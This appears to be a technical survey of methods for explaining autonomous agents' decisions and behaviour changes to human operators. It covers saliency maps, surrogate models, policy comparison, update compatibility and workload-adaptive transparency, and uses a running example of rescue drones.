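Counterfactuals have helped people in simpler settings. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Olson and colleagues of an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they viewed counterfactual screens.

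Researchers also use "counterfactual" for other questions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for different *actions* that would have led to a better outcome. Another kind of counterfactual changes the system's priorities. With the drones' separated values, the two plans would tie if saving battery counted 3.4 times as much, since 2.0 − 3.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0. This calculation assumes the rest of the flight would stay the same, but drones trained with the new priority might fly quite differently.

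### Marking what mattered in the input

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected a decision. The heatmaps that exposed the horse classifier's source tags were of this kind. For a system that acts, a common method calculates how much *Q*(*s*, *a*) would change if each pixel changed slightly. The result is often a vague patch of light. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) removes whole objects instead:

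*w* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*_o, *a*)

Here *s*_o is the same picture with object *o* painted over in the background colour. A positive *w* means that the object raised the value of the action. In a test with 40 people, half the trials paired a short clip of the game Ms. Pacman with its true maps and half with maps from another clip. Participants were right 61% of the time about whether the clip and maps matched, compared with about 50% for guessing.

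The method would erase the ferry lane from the rescue drones' chart and probably show that the lane mattered a great deal. The operator already knows that from watching where the drones went. The map would not show which aim the lane served or what change would have sent the drones elsewhere. Such maps are also not always reliable, according to work by Atrey and colleagues that Elashkin and Grumberg cite.

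Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran one of the few direct comparisons. They trained agents to pursue four different goals in Ms. Pacman, including losing a life as fast as possible, and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. Guessing would give 25%. Participants scored:

- 53.0% with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training;
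- 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 time steps;
- 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action;
- 22.5% with a saliency map.

When people used the saliency map to identify the system's goal, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues explain that viewers assume the network relies on the same things as a person with that goal would, and consistently pick the wrong goal when it does not. The comparison put saliency maps at a disadvantage because they concern the next action, not the long-term goal. Even so, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, so an operator who finds a map clear may still have misread it.

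Saliency maps may work better when combined with another kind of explanation. In the strategy game, Anderson and colleagues found that only people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. The maps helped them notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and the bars showed what it was trying to gain. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found reward bars more useful than HIGHLIGHTS clips for identifying agents' priorities, although adding the clips helped when two agents' priorities were nearly the same.

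Rachum and colleagues propose a harder test. They plan to break agents on purpose, for example by training a data-centre cooling system on summer weather and running it in winter. A language model will then try to repair each agent using explanations from one method, and the method will be scored on how well the repaired agent performs. Some runs will include no explanation, because no method had beaten that baseline in earlier work on automated evaluation. The team has published the design but no results. A method that helps with repairs between missions also may not help an operator during a mission.

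### A simpler model that imitates the system

Reward decomposition requires engineers to change how the system is trained. When they cannot, because the system is finished or belongs to a supplier, they can fit a **surrogate model**, a simpler, human-readable model that imitates the system's outputs.

A surrogate may cover a single decision. LIME, as Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, in *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, describe it, makes many altered copies of one input, records what the complex model does with each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights then indicate what mattered near that input. SHAP also alters the input, but it divides the difference between the model's actual and average output among the variables:

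*f*(*x*) − E[*f*] = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_k

Each φ is one variable's share. For images, the explanations from both methods consist of pixels or patches of pixels, but Stramandinoli and colleagues think operators prefer concepts they already use in their work.

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, imitated a whole system and turned the result into sentences. Their system controlled two crewless boats on the Charles River in Boston, one carrying out a survey and the other looking for obstacles. The framework works as follows:

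1. A program listens to the boats' internal messages and records five variables, such as the current objective and whether there is an obstacle, along with what the boat is doing. Ten simulated missions gave 5,056 records.
2. A decision tree, a chart of successive questions, learns to predict which of six behaviours the boat is carrying out, such as surveying, waiting or avoiding an obstacle.
3. SHAP estimates how much each variable contributed to the tree's prediction.
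4. A set of grammar rules turns the behaviour and its apparent cause into a sentence for the operator.

In simulation, the tree predicted the behaviour correctly 89.8% of the time. On 1,331 new records from a trial on the river, it was correct 99% of the time. The trial left out one of the behaviours that the tree had confused with others in simulation, so the higher figure does not mean that the method works better on real water.

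In one scenario, the framework gave a false explanation because one variable had a misleading value after a survey had begun. The tree had used three variables for that prediction, but SHAP attributed it to the current objective alone. Engineers checking the error would therefore have found two different accounts of its cause, neither of which came from the boat's own software. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the software also used an internal state they had not recorded. They had not yet formally tested the explanations on users. The software they imitated also followed fixed decision logic, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to a learned policy.

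A surrogate can match every recorded output and still give the wrong reason. Suppose the rescue drones favour the lane whenever ferries are timetabled to run, and all the archived alarms from ferry hours came in daylight. A surrogate without access to the timetable could reproduce every decision with the rule "search the lane first by day", but the rule would fail once the company added an evening ferry. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that explanations made after the fact need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. The same may be true of reasons that a system writes for its own actions.

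### Whether to explain an opaque model at all

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use models that are readable from the start. If an explanation agreed with the opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. If it disagrees in some cases, it is wrong in those cases, and the user cannot tell which they are. Rudin also disputed the view that readable models must be less accurate, arguing that they can often match opaque ones when the variables mean something to people.

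The pneumonia model with 56 graphs supports her, since it predicted slightly better than the best opaque method on the same data. The boat results also give her some support, since the decision tree was as accurate on the five recorded variables as a neural network, which scored 89.9%. But both only had to name what a boat was doing, which is much easier than steering it.

Her critics reply that on some tasks no readable model performs as well as a complex one. Stramandinoli and colleagues write that high performance very often requires complex models, but they offer no comparison to support this. The critics' argument is strongest for images, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a reader.

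The rescue drones do both kinds of work. Spotting a head among waves probably needs a neural network. Choosing where to search first depends on a few quantities that people can name, such as wind, current, battery charge and distance to the ferry lane. The engineers could train a readable model to make that choice and compare its results with the opaque policy's. If both find the same number of people, the station has little reason to keep the opaque one. A readable policy trained on the same records would probably favour the ferry lane too, but someone could see that preference in the model before the drones took off.

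## Explaining that behaviour has changed, and why

An operator who reads a policy before take-off can see that the drones favour the ferry lane, but not whether they favoured it the day before. To find out what has changed, someone has to compare the system with an earlier version. Otherwise people discover the change while the system is running. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) describes what happened in September 2023 after Tesla released a new test version of its driving software. One car swerved towards the median of a highway at high speed, and the driver had to take over. Several other drivers reported similar problems, and there was widespread confusion about what had changed.

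### Retraining, continued learning and self-adjustment

When a developer retrains a system, the new version arrives on a known date, and engineers can keep the old one for comparison. The rescue drones change this way every night.

A system that uses continued learning keeps adjusting its weights while it works. These changes have no release date, and behaviour may shift in steps too small for anyone to notice. Engineers have to save copies of the system at regular intervals, or they will have no earlier version to compare it with.

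With self-adjustment, the weights stay the same and the software changes a setting, such as search altitude, to suit the conditions. An operator who can see haze will probably understand why the drones are flying lower. But if the software is responding to a drop in an internal score that the screen doesn't show, the operator sees the drones behave differently in what looks like the same situation.

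### Whether the world has changed or the policy has

Developers often retrain a system because its surroundings have changed. *Self-adaptive Artificial Intelligence* (de Lemos and Grześ, 2019) describes **concept drift**, in which the system or its environment changes and a model learned from older data stops being accurate. Drift detection compares recent records with earlier ones to find such changes.

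The simplest method is to monitor the error rate. Suppose the drones previously found the missing person in the first area they searched in 70% of alarms. If nothing has changed, the share in the next 100 alarms should be close to 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A share of 55% would be 3.3 standard errors below 70%. A common rule is to issue a warning at two standard errors and declare drift at three. With only 25 alarms, the standard error is 9.2 points and the same fall would not trigger a warning, so the station has to decide how long to wait for a more reliable answer.

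This method needs outcomes, which a rescue station may learn late or never. Engineers can compare the inputs instead, such as the wind, the time of day and the position of each alarm. This gives an earlier warning but reacts to harmless changes, such as a holiday season that brings more alarms from beaches. It also misses cases where the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed, for example if the ferry company closes the open deck and passengers stop watching the water.

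Drift detection tracks changes in the world, so it can't show the operator whether the policy has changed. To check that, engineers have to compare the old and new policies on the same situations. Each morning they could run the same 500 archived alarms through both policies and list every alarm for which π_new(*s*) ≠ π_old(*s*). Because the alarms are identical, any difference in output must come from the system. Like a short log, the archive can still miss a rare new behaviour.

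### Clips of two versions parting

A replay may produce a long list of differences, most of them trivial. In *I Don’t Think So*, Amitai and Amir present an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that picks out a few to show people. They designed it to compare any two agents, but it works in the same way for two versions of one system:

1. One version, the leader, carries out a simulated mission. At every step, the program checks what the other version would do.
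2. Where the two actions differ, the other version continues on its own for a fixed number of steps, and the program records where it ends up.
3. The program goes back to the point where they parted and follows the leader until the next difference.
4. After a set number of missions, the versions swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. The program ranks the differences and turns the top five into clips that show both versions on screen together.

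The ranking uses the value estimates of both versions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The value of a situation, *V*(*s*), is the sum of the two versions' estimates for it. The importance of a difference is the gap in value between the situations the versions reach after *h* steps:

importance = |*V*(*s*_leader) − *V*(*s*_other)|

If two cars pass a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is zero. The importance is high when both sets of estimates rate one outcome as good and the other as bad.

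Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people recruited online, who watched programs play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best program averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw the DISAGREEMENTS clips picked the better program significantly more often than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS clips of each. The HIGHLIGHTS group had trouble with the best program, apparently because one clip showed its frog leaping between logs as if it couldn't decide where to go. The DISAGREEMENTS group may have done better partly because they saw both programs on screen at once, while the HIGHLIGHTS group did not.

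A second experiment, in which 45 people judged the driving style of simulated cars, gave weaker results. The new clips had a significant advantage in one comparison, largely because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. The new clips did not make people more confident in either experiment.

At the rescue station, the algorithm would record the ferry lane as a difference but might not show it. Suppose the old version rates the situation at the end of the old route at 0.80 and the new version rates it at 0.76, a total of 1.56. The two versions rate the end of the new route at 0.79 and 0.78 respectively, a total of 1.57. The importance is the gap between the totals, 0.01, so almost any difference in how the versions handle a squall would rank higher. Engineers could instead rank differences by how often they occur or how far apart the routes lie, and either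 would probably move the ferry lane up the list.

Two versions may differ because they pursue different aims or because one is better at the same task. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) separates these cases. The method keeps only differences in which both policies are fairly confident in their choice, then runs each policy for some further steps. If one policy's rating of its own outcome is far higher than the other's, the method attributes the difference to ability and discards it. It counts the remaining differences as preferences. It would probably count the ferry lane as one, because each version rates its own route highly. Yet both versions may have the same aim of finding the person quickly and differ only in their estimates of where the person is.

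People can see that a system's behaviour has changed without knowing whether the new version is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, using a program that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the program's moves, and the software switched to another ready-made policy that fitted the corrections better. One group only received a notice of the update. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side, then accepted or rejected the update. Depending on the group, they saw the policies on the same board, a random board, or the board where the policies' scores differed most.

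People tend to assume that their feedback has helped. Clips from the board with the largest difference in scores significantly improved their judgement, especially when the update had made the program worse. However, the researchers chose that board using the true scoring rule, which they had also shown to the participants. A rescue station can calculate how far apart two routes are, but it has no true score for either.

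### Comparing the models themselves

Two versions of a system can behave identically on every test and still rely on different features of the input. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, deliberately built such versions. They trained simple models to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, and chose 15 mushrooms on which all the models agreed. They had trained one model mostly on smooth-capped mushrooms, so it rarely relied on cap texture, which the original model often used. Replaying those 15 cases would have shown no change, though the models could differ on other mushrooms.

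Comparing models from the inside is easiest when people can read them. With a model made of graphs, such as the one Caruana's team built for pneumonia, engineers can subtract one version from the other term by term:

*g*_new − *g*_old = Δβ₀ + Σ Δ*f*_j(*x*_j) + Σ Δ*f*_ij(*x*_i, *x*_j)

Here Δ means the new value minus the old one. If a model of this kind chose where to search first, an overnight change in how it treats the ferry lane might raise part of the curve for distance to the lane. A curve can also move without a change in behaviour. When two variables nearly always go together, such as daylight and ferry traffic, one curve may rise while the other falls by the same amount, leaving the choice the same in almost every alarm.

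In a neural network, retraining can change nearly every weight, and most of those changes may have no visible effect. Engineers could even swap two neurons, along with all their connections, without affecting the output. A *crosscoder*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2024, gets around this by fitting one sparse autoencoder to both versions together. Each feature has a single activity level *f*_i for a given input, but its own direction in each version:

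*x*_old ≈ Σ *f*_i *d*_i,old and *x*_new ≈ Σ *f*_i *d*_i,new

If a feature's direction is long in the new version and close to zero in the old one, the feature is probably new. Researchers later found that the fitting procedure can make a shared feature look as if only one version has it. Most of this work concerns language models.

### Tracing an adjustment to its trigger

For the reason behind a change, self-adjusting software is the easiest case, because engineers usually build it around a loop that can record its own steps. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) traces the loop to IBM's work on "autonomic computing", which took its inspiration from the part of the nervous system that regulates the body without conscious effort. As *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) sets out, a managing part of the software watches over a managed part and performs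 four functions, all of which draw on shared knowledge. For drones that meet haze, the loop could run like this:

- **Monitor:** The software measures visibility and estimates that the cameras now detect 40% of the people they pass over at 80 metres.
- **Analyse:** This is below the required 60%, so the software looks for alternatives.
- **Plan:** At 80 metres a drone covers 2 square kilometres an hour, which at 40% detection is worth 0.8 square kilometres of perfect searching. At 40 metres it covers only 1.2 but detects 80%, which is worth 0.96. The software chooses 40 metres.
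- **Execute:** The drones descend.

If the software logs each step, an explanation can include what triggered the change in behaviour and the trade-off involved: "Flying at 40 metres because of haze. Better detection, but covering the area takes two-thirds longer." The second sentence is more useful to an operator who knows it will be dark in an hour.

The log is less informative where the loop contains a learned component. If a neural network produced the estimate of 40%, the explanation ends with that number. If a learned policy does the planning, the trade-off lies in the reward. In the bike-sharing simulation that Gajcin and colleagues used, for example, the reward is

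*R* = −100 × (missing bicycles) − 0.01 × (bicycles moved)

The system is penalised as much for one missing bicycle as for moving 10,000, and an operator who knew this would not be surprised to see bicycles moving all day. The system is "self-adaptive" in that it responds to changing demand, but its policy stayed fixed after training, so explanations of its decisions do not address a change in the policy.

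Some researchers add a second loop for explanation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) describes MAB-EX, in which software monitors the system, analyses its behaviour for factors that could explain it, builds an explanation from an abstract model, and presents it to a specific audience. The survey also describes a research roadmap whose example is a crewless passenger ferry. Passengers and operators must both be able to trust the ferry, and they would presumably need different explanations of the same change of course.

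Language models could turn such logs into sentences. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) finds them promising for explaining code, decision models and logs, but describes the work on the first two as preliminary. Explanations of code mostly cover what is written in it, but after an adjustment an operator needs to know how the code behaves when it runs.

### Tracing a new habit to its training records

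Retraining a system leaves no record of what caused a change in its behaviour. The cause could be new training data, a revised reward, altered code or chance. Chance can play a part because training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. Engineers can run experiments to tell these causes apart.

Suppose the engineers retrain the drones' policy ten times on the old records, with different random starts, and the habit of searching the ferry lane first never appears. They then add the latest day's records and retrain ten more times, and it appears every time. The new records are almost certainly the cause. Next they leave out one group of records at a time. If the habit disappears when they leave out the finds that ferry passengers reported, those reports are the cause, and the operator has a strong reason to doubt the habit. But if one training run takes a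 night, these experiments need more than twenty nights of computing. The station would need many more machines to finish before the next version replaced this one.

De Lemos and Grześ would prefer to avoid repeated retraining, which they compare to a control system without feedback that can cope with only a narrow range of changes. They propose using interpretability methods to work out which nodes of a neural network to inhibit or excite as the data drift, so that software could correct the model directly, without human involvement. Such a system could log exactly what it changed and the drift that prompted each change. But their position paper reports no experiments, and an operator could do little with a list of nodes. The system would also replace a nightly update with changes that could come at any time.

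### Whether people notice on their own

Explaining a change would matter less if operators could reliably spot it. Mohanty and colleagues tested this with 252 people recruited online, who tried to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, the software randomly chose either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft face recognition model, without telling participants which, and the model returned a ranked list of similar faces. The old model returned 378 faces on average and the new one 20. After every trial but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial.

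Participants were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. They noticed 57% of real changes but also reported a change in 62% of the comparisons without one. The screen showed the number of results and the response time for both trials, but neither significantly affected their judgements. They based their judgements on how accurate the model had seemed, which also depended on the photograph.

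| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in the database that the model retrieved | 54% | 76% |
| Matches in the results that people found | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| People's claimed matches that were correct | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| False matches when the results contained no match | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Without knowing which model they had, people rated the new one as more accurate, scrolled through about 12 fewer results and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. The update changed how they worked, even though they could not say when it had happened. They found slightly more of the available matches with the new model, but their performance did not differ significantly on the other two measures.

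An operator who has used one version for weeks might do better than people who switched models every few minutes. The researchers' second study followed ten regular users of a website for identifying such photographs. The site told them that a new model was available, without further details, and let them switch between the two for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They also formed contradictory theories about the models. Two users thought the old model paid attention to headgear, another suspected that the new one read writing on the photographs, and some found the old one slower, although both took the same time. Ten people are too few to show how common such theories are, but even these experienced users, who knew the model was new, had to guess how it differed.

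### The smallest correction that makes sense of the change

An explanation of a change has to leave out most of the details. The computer scientists Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati developed a method they call **model reconciliation** for deciding which details to keep. It treats surprise as a mismatch between the model the system plans with and the model the person expects it to use. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the system's plan the best one under that model.

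Suppose the operator and the new policy differ on three points:

| | Operator's model | System's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early find at the last known position | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of an early find in the ferry lane | 20% | 50% |
| Loss from a detour on the way to the lane | none | 8 points |

The system's figures are 50 − 8 = 42% for the lane and 40% for the last known position, so it starts with the lane. The operator's figures are 20% and 45%. Correcting only the operator's figure for the lane would put the lane first, because 50% is more than 45%. Neither of the other corrections would do this alone. So the shortest explanation is "The system now expects an early find in the ferry lane in half of such cases."

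That explanation stops working if the operator later learns about the detour. The lane then falls to 42% in the operator's model, below the 45% for the last known position, and the plan looks wrong again. The researchers therefore define a second, longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the system's model. Here it would correct both percentages, because the lane is then ahead whether or not the operator learns about the detour.

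The method was designed for planning software with an explicit model of actions, conditions and costs. A learned policy may have no such model, so engineers would have to build an approximate one, as well as estimate what the operator believes. The method also treats the system's model as correct and changes only the operator's. If the 50% reflects watchful ferry passengers, a successful explanation would lead the operator to adopt the system's mistake.

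### A better version that makes the team worse

An update can improve a system's accuracy and still harm the people who work with it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic model for her older patients, for whom it is right 95% of the time. An update raises its accuracy for all patients to 98% but introduces new mistakes for older ones. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting the model for her older patients, even though it has become worse for them.

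Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure how well an update fits in with users' experience. **Compatibility** is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 88, but the new one is right in only 72 of the 80 cases the old one got right. Compatibility is 72/80 = 0.90. An operator has learned which 80 cases the old version handles well. She accepts its answers there and handles the other 20 correctly herself, so the team gets all 100 right. After the update she does the same, and the team gets 72 + 20 = 92 right. The new version is also right in 16 of the other 20 cases, but this doesn't help because she still handles those herself.

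If someone told her exactly where the new version fails, she could get all 100 right again while handling only 12 cases instead of 20. Without that information, the team makes eight fewer correct decisions with the improved version than it did with the old one.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online participants worked on a simulated assembly line and learned over many rounds when to trust an AI system's recommendations. The system was updated at round 75. When the update was more accurate but made errors in cases where people had learned to trust it, the team's performance fell. When the update was compatible, meaning that it avoided such errors, people benefited from the improvement. The researchers also found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

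Their remedy is to add a penalty when training the new version:

minimise *L* + λ*D*

*L* is the ordinary measure of error. *D*, which they call dissonance, penalises new errors in cases that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose engineers can choose between the version above, with 12 errors of which 8 are new, and another with 14 errors of which only 1 is new. If *L* counts all errors and *D* counts the new ones, the versions score 12 + 8λ and 14 + λ, so the less accurate one has the lower, better score once λ exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29). The operator who keeps to her old habits would get 79 + 20 = 99 cases right with the less accurate version, seven more than with the other.

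On the three tasks, the researchers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell faster. The penalty therefore reduces how much developers have to explain, but Microsoft concludes that they still need to tell users how the model has changed when the loss of accuracy becomes too great.

Compatibility is harder to apply to the rescue drones. It requires knowing which answers were right, and the station's records of finds may be biased towards the ferry lane. If so, the penalty would preserve the old version's answers that those records counted as right, whether or not they were. The measure also counts every case equally, so eight new errors lower it by the same amount whether they cause a few minutes' delay or a death.

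### New reasons for the same answers

An update can also change a system's explanations while its answers stay the same. Wang and Yin studied how people react to this, using their mushroom models and similar ones that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. Participants judged 15 cases with one model, learned that an updated one had replaced it, and judged 15 more. For each case they saw the model's prediction and the two features that had contributed most to it. Everyone within an experiment saw the same predictions, but after the update the highlighted features matched the old model's fully, about half the time or hardly ever, depending on the participant.

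In the mushroom experiment, with 361 people who knew little about the subject, the changed explanations had no reliable effect on trust or satisfaction. Most people have some idea of what makes a loan risky, and with loans the effect depended on whether the explanations became more or less sensible. For 394 people, the old model's explanations cited features that seem irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, and the largest change replaced them with sensible ones, such as income. Satisfaction rose by nearly 0.4 standard deviations compared with that of people whose explanations stayed the same. For another 412 people, sensible features were replaced by irrelevant ones, and satisfaction fell by about as much. Self-reported trust moved in the same directions, more clearly among people who had understood the old model.

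None of this reliably changed how often people followed the model's predictions. Among those who had understood the old model, people who noticed a larger change in the explanations were more likely to believe that the model had become more accurate, although nobody had told them so. The researchers had chosen the first 15 cases to repeat three simple patterns, but fewer than a third of participants in each experiment answered all three questions about the old model correctly, so the rest had no accurate mental model for the update to contradict.

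Wang and Yin suggest highlighting the parts of an explanation that have changed and giving the reason. For the rescue operator, such a message might read: "You expect the drones to start at the last known position. By day, they now start with the ferry lane if it is within five kilometres. They changed because of recent finds, most of them reported by ferry passengers." Without the mention of ferry passengers, the message would sound just as sensible and might satisfy the operator just as well, but it would give the operator no reason to ask who was watching the rest of the sea.

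## Cognitive companions and the timing of explanations

A message about ferry passengers helps the rescue operator only if it arrives while the operator still has time to act and attention to read it. In the middle of a squall, the operator may dismiss it unread. Most of the displays and summaries described so far stay the same whether the operator is idle or overwhelmed. A **cognitive companion** is software that sits between the operator and the autonomous system and selects, condenses and times information to suit the operator's workload.

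### The Swedish project

In October 2015 the Wallenberg Autonomous Systems Program (WASP) announced its first six research projects, each funded with three to six million Swedish kronor a year. One project concerned how people communicate with vehicles, robots and other autonomous agents. Its coordinator, Anders Ynnerman of Linköping University, wanted people to be able to base decisions on enormous amounts of information, presented in a way that was "both humane and easy to understand".

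Chalmers' *Interaction and Communication with Autonomous Agents in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2016) gives the project's dates as 2016 to 2019 and its partners as Chalmers, Linköping, Lund and KTH. It describes cognitive companions as decision support systems "designed to adaptively reduce the cognitive load" caused by large, rapid flows of information, while "ensuring mission-critical decision timescales". These two aims can conflict, because reducing load usually means withholding some information, which an operator with a deadline may turn out to need.

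The project's output is hard to trace. Chalmers lists no publications for it, but the university last updated the entry in March 2016, too early for results. The closest work is Linköping University's research on air traffic control. *Amplify teamwork with automation*, from Linköping, describes a "digital colleague" to relieve controllers who run airports from a distance, partly by giving them information as sound. It also describes a Digital Tower Assistant, envisioned as a companion for controllers handling several remote airports at once. The assistant belongs to RESKILL, which ran from 2016 to 2021 and published early papers in 2019, including one on where tower controllers look while they work. A sister project deals with *Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft*. Linköping credits RESKILL to Swedish aviation, maritime and transport agencies and does not link its air traffic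 work to WASP. Its account covers aims and early papers but includes no test of whether a companion reduced anyone's workload.

### What a companion has to do

A companion at the rescue station would first have to estimate the operator's state. Engineers at Aurora Flight Sciences use eye trackers and heart rate monitors to estimate a pilot's workload, fatigue and situation awareness. Other researchers infer the operator's state from behaviour, taking slow answers as a sign of high load and rejected recommendations as a sign of low trust. Both methods are indirect and can be wrong. For example, an operator may answer slowly to be careful.

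The companion also has to keep track of the autonomous system. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) argues that each user needs an individual version of the explanation model, from which software generates explanations, because people differ in prior knowledge, preferences and attention. The model also needs updating whenever the system changes through learning, self-adjustment or a new release. Otherwise, the rescue companion would explain a policy the system no longer follows. The paper leaves the techniques for these updates to future work.

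Another choice is what to explain and in how much detail. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021), which is about rooms and buildings with intelligent devices, proposes a rule to avoid giving users too many explanations. The need for an explanation rises with the complexity and cost of a behaviour and falls as the behaviour recurs. By this rule, operators should get an explanation of the first flight to the ferry lane but hardly any explanation of the fiftieth.

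A long explanation can also be given in parts. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) objected that earlier methods relied on people understanding an explanation however much information it contained. They adapted model reconciliation so that a person receives the corrections to their model in parts during the task. However, the parts can depend on one another. If the rescue operator hears about the extra travel to the ferry lane before the higher chance of an early find there, the plan looks worse than it did before the explanation began. Zakershahrak and colleagues tested their methods with people in a simulated rover task and measured workload with the NASA questionnaire.

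Finally, a companion can learn from the operator's responses, such as which messages the operator asks about and which they dismiss. These responses are also ambiguous, since an operator may dismiss a message because it is familiar or because they are busy with two drones that have just lost contact.

### A controller that varies how much it shows

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built and tested a controller that does several of these jobs. Online participants searched 15 buildings per mission as quickly as possible, choosing light or heavy armour before each one. The table gives how many seconds each choice took, including 20 seconds of recovery for anyone in light armour who met gunmen.

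| | No gunmen inside | Gunmen inside |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 | 23 |
| Heavy armour | 7 | 7 |

A robot surveyed each building and recommended light or heavy armour. Half the buildings held gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this figure. When it recommended light armour, there was a 30% chance of gunmen, so a participant who obeyed would lose 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 in heavy armour. When it recommended heavy armour, a participant who wore light armour instead would lose 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 seconds on average. Someone with only the recommendation to go on should therefore have worn heavy armour every time.

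The robot's report came at three levels of transparency. The low level gave its finding and recommendation, the medium level added a bar showing the danger it had sensed, and the high level added seven thermal images from inside the building.

To decide which level to show, the researchers modelled the participant as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a model of something whose state is hidden, changes with certain probabilities in response to inputs, and gives off visible signs. It has these elements:

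- **States:** Trust is low or high, and workload is low or high.
- **Actions:** These are the robot's recommendation, whether its previous recommendation proved right, and the transparency level. The controller can set only the transparency level.
- **Observations:** The controller registers whether the participant follows the recommendation and how long the answer takes.
- **Reward:** This is a weighted total of the time lost through decisions and the time spent making them.

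The researchers estimated the probabilities from 196 people who had played one mission at each fixed level. In the resulting model, a person with high trust follows the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it 99.7% of the time. An answer in less than about 1.2 seconds points to low workload. After each answer *o*, the controller revises its belief *b* about the hidden state:

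*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′) Σ_s P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum covers how the state may have shifted since the last building, and the first factor covers how well each state fits the answer. A new participant starts with an 87% chance of high trust. If the participant rejects the first recommendation, and one ignores any shift in state, that chance falls to

0.871 × 0.0213 / (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.9971) ≈ 0.13

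The reward combines two penalties:

*R* = ζ*R*_T + (1 − ζ)*R*_W

*R*_T is the negative of the expected number of seconds from the armour table. *R*_W is the negative of the expected response time, which is about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload. A larger ζ puts more weight on good decisions and less on quick ones. The controller picks the transparency level with the highest expected reward over the rest of the mission, averaged over its belief about the state. It discounts rewards from later buildings. To simplify the calculation, it assumes the hidden state will become visible after the next step.

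With ζ = 0.50, the controller mostly used the medium level of transparency and never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. With ζ = 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when the participant very probably trusted the robot, to prevent blind obedience. Judging by the fitted model, low transparency could also be tiring. The medium level relieved people already under high workload better than the low level did, perhaps because a bare recommendation left them confused.

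The researchers then tested the controller on 197 new participants across two experiments. Of the fixed levels, high transparency, which always showed participants the images, produced the best decisions and the slowest answers. The adaptive versions fell between constant high and constant low transparency on both measures. With ζ = 0.91, participants made better decisions than under constant medium transparency but took longer. The controller therefore lets a designer choose a balance between accuracy and speed.

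Part of the reason may be that the reward formula treats the chance that the participant obeys and the chance that the robot is right as unrelated. The thermal images are useful because they connect the two. A person who sees gunmen in an image can reject that particular recommendation, but the model records this as a loss of trust. Akash and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They assumed that trust and workload do not affect each other, and they fitted the model to missions with constant transparency, although the controller sometimes changed the level abruptly from one building to the next.

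The method would also have less data at a rescue station. In the game, every mission supplied 15 answers, and each recommendation soon proved right or wrong. The rescue operator might make three such decisions in a shift and learn days later, or never, whether the ferry lane was the right place to start.

### Predicting when another model will be wrong

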